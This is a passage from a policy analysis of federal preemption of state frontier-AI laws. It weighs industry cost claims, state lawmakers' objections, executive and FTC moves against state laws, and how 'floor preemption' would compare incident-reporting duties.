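The argument for a single national rule is that a model trained in Texas and sold in every state is a national product. Dean Ball has drafted a statute under which the federal government would regulate developers and the states would regulate use and deployment. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, warned at a December 1 panel that conflicting rules could be especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

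That argument is stronger for AI law in general than for frontier law, because the three state frontier statutes share a definition of a frontier model and place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue CCIA expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws generally, so it does not show what section 9 would save.

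State lawmakers reply that they acted because Congress did not. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze and warning that the industry would "weaponize" it in court, according to Broadband Breakfast. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose frontier bill failed this year, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, which puts him closer to the FRONTIER Act's sponsors than that remark suggests.

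States have also found and corrected mistakes faster than Congress could. New York shortened California's reporting deadline, and Illinois added audits. If Congress had copied SB 53 in 2025 and preempted everything else, nobody would have tried either change. Uniform rules would be more useful once there is better evidence about which rules work.

The administration has tried to restrict state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" rules. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports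 that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, denies that the commission has the power to preempt state law. Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department, so the administration's theory remains largely untested.

Trahan's November summary proposes "floor preemption", under which states could keep laws more protective than the federal one. That would preserve experiments like Illinois's, but someone would have to decide what counts as "more protective". Suppose a state required companies to report incidents within 48 hours, but only if someone was hurt, while federal law allowed 72 hours and also covered near misses. A judge comparing the laws as a whole might strike down the state law because it covers fewer incidents, while a judge comparing them duty by duty could keep the 48-hour deadline for injuries and apply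 the federal rule to everything else. The bill should require duty-by-duty comparison, because it is easier to apply and a company could comply with both laws by meeting the earlier deadline.
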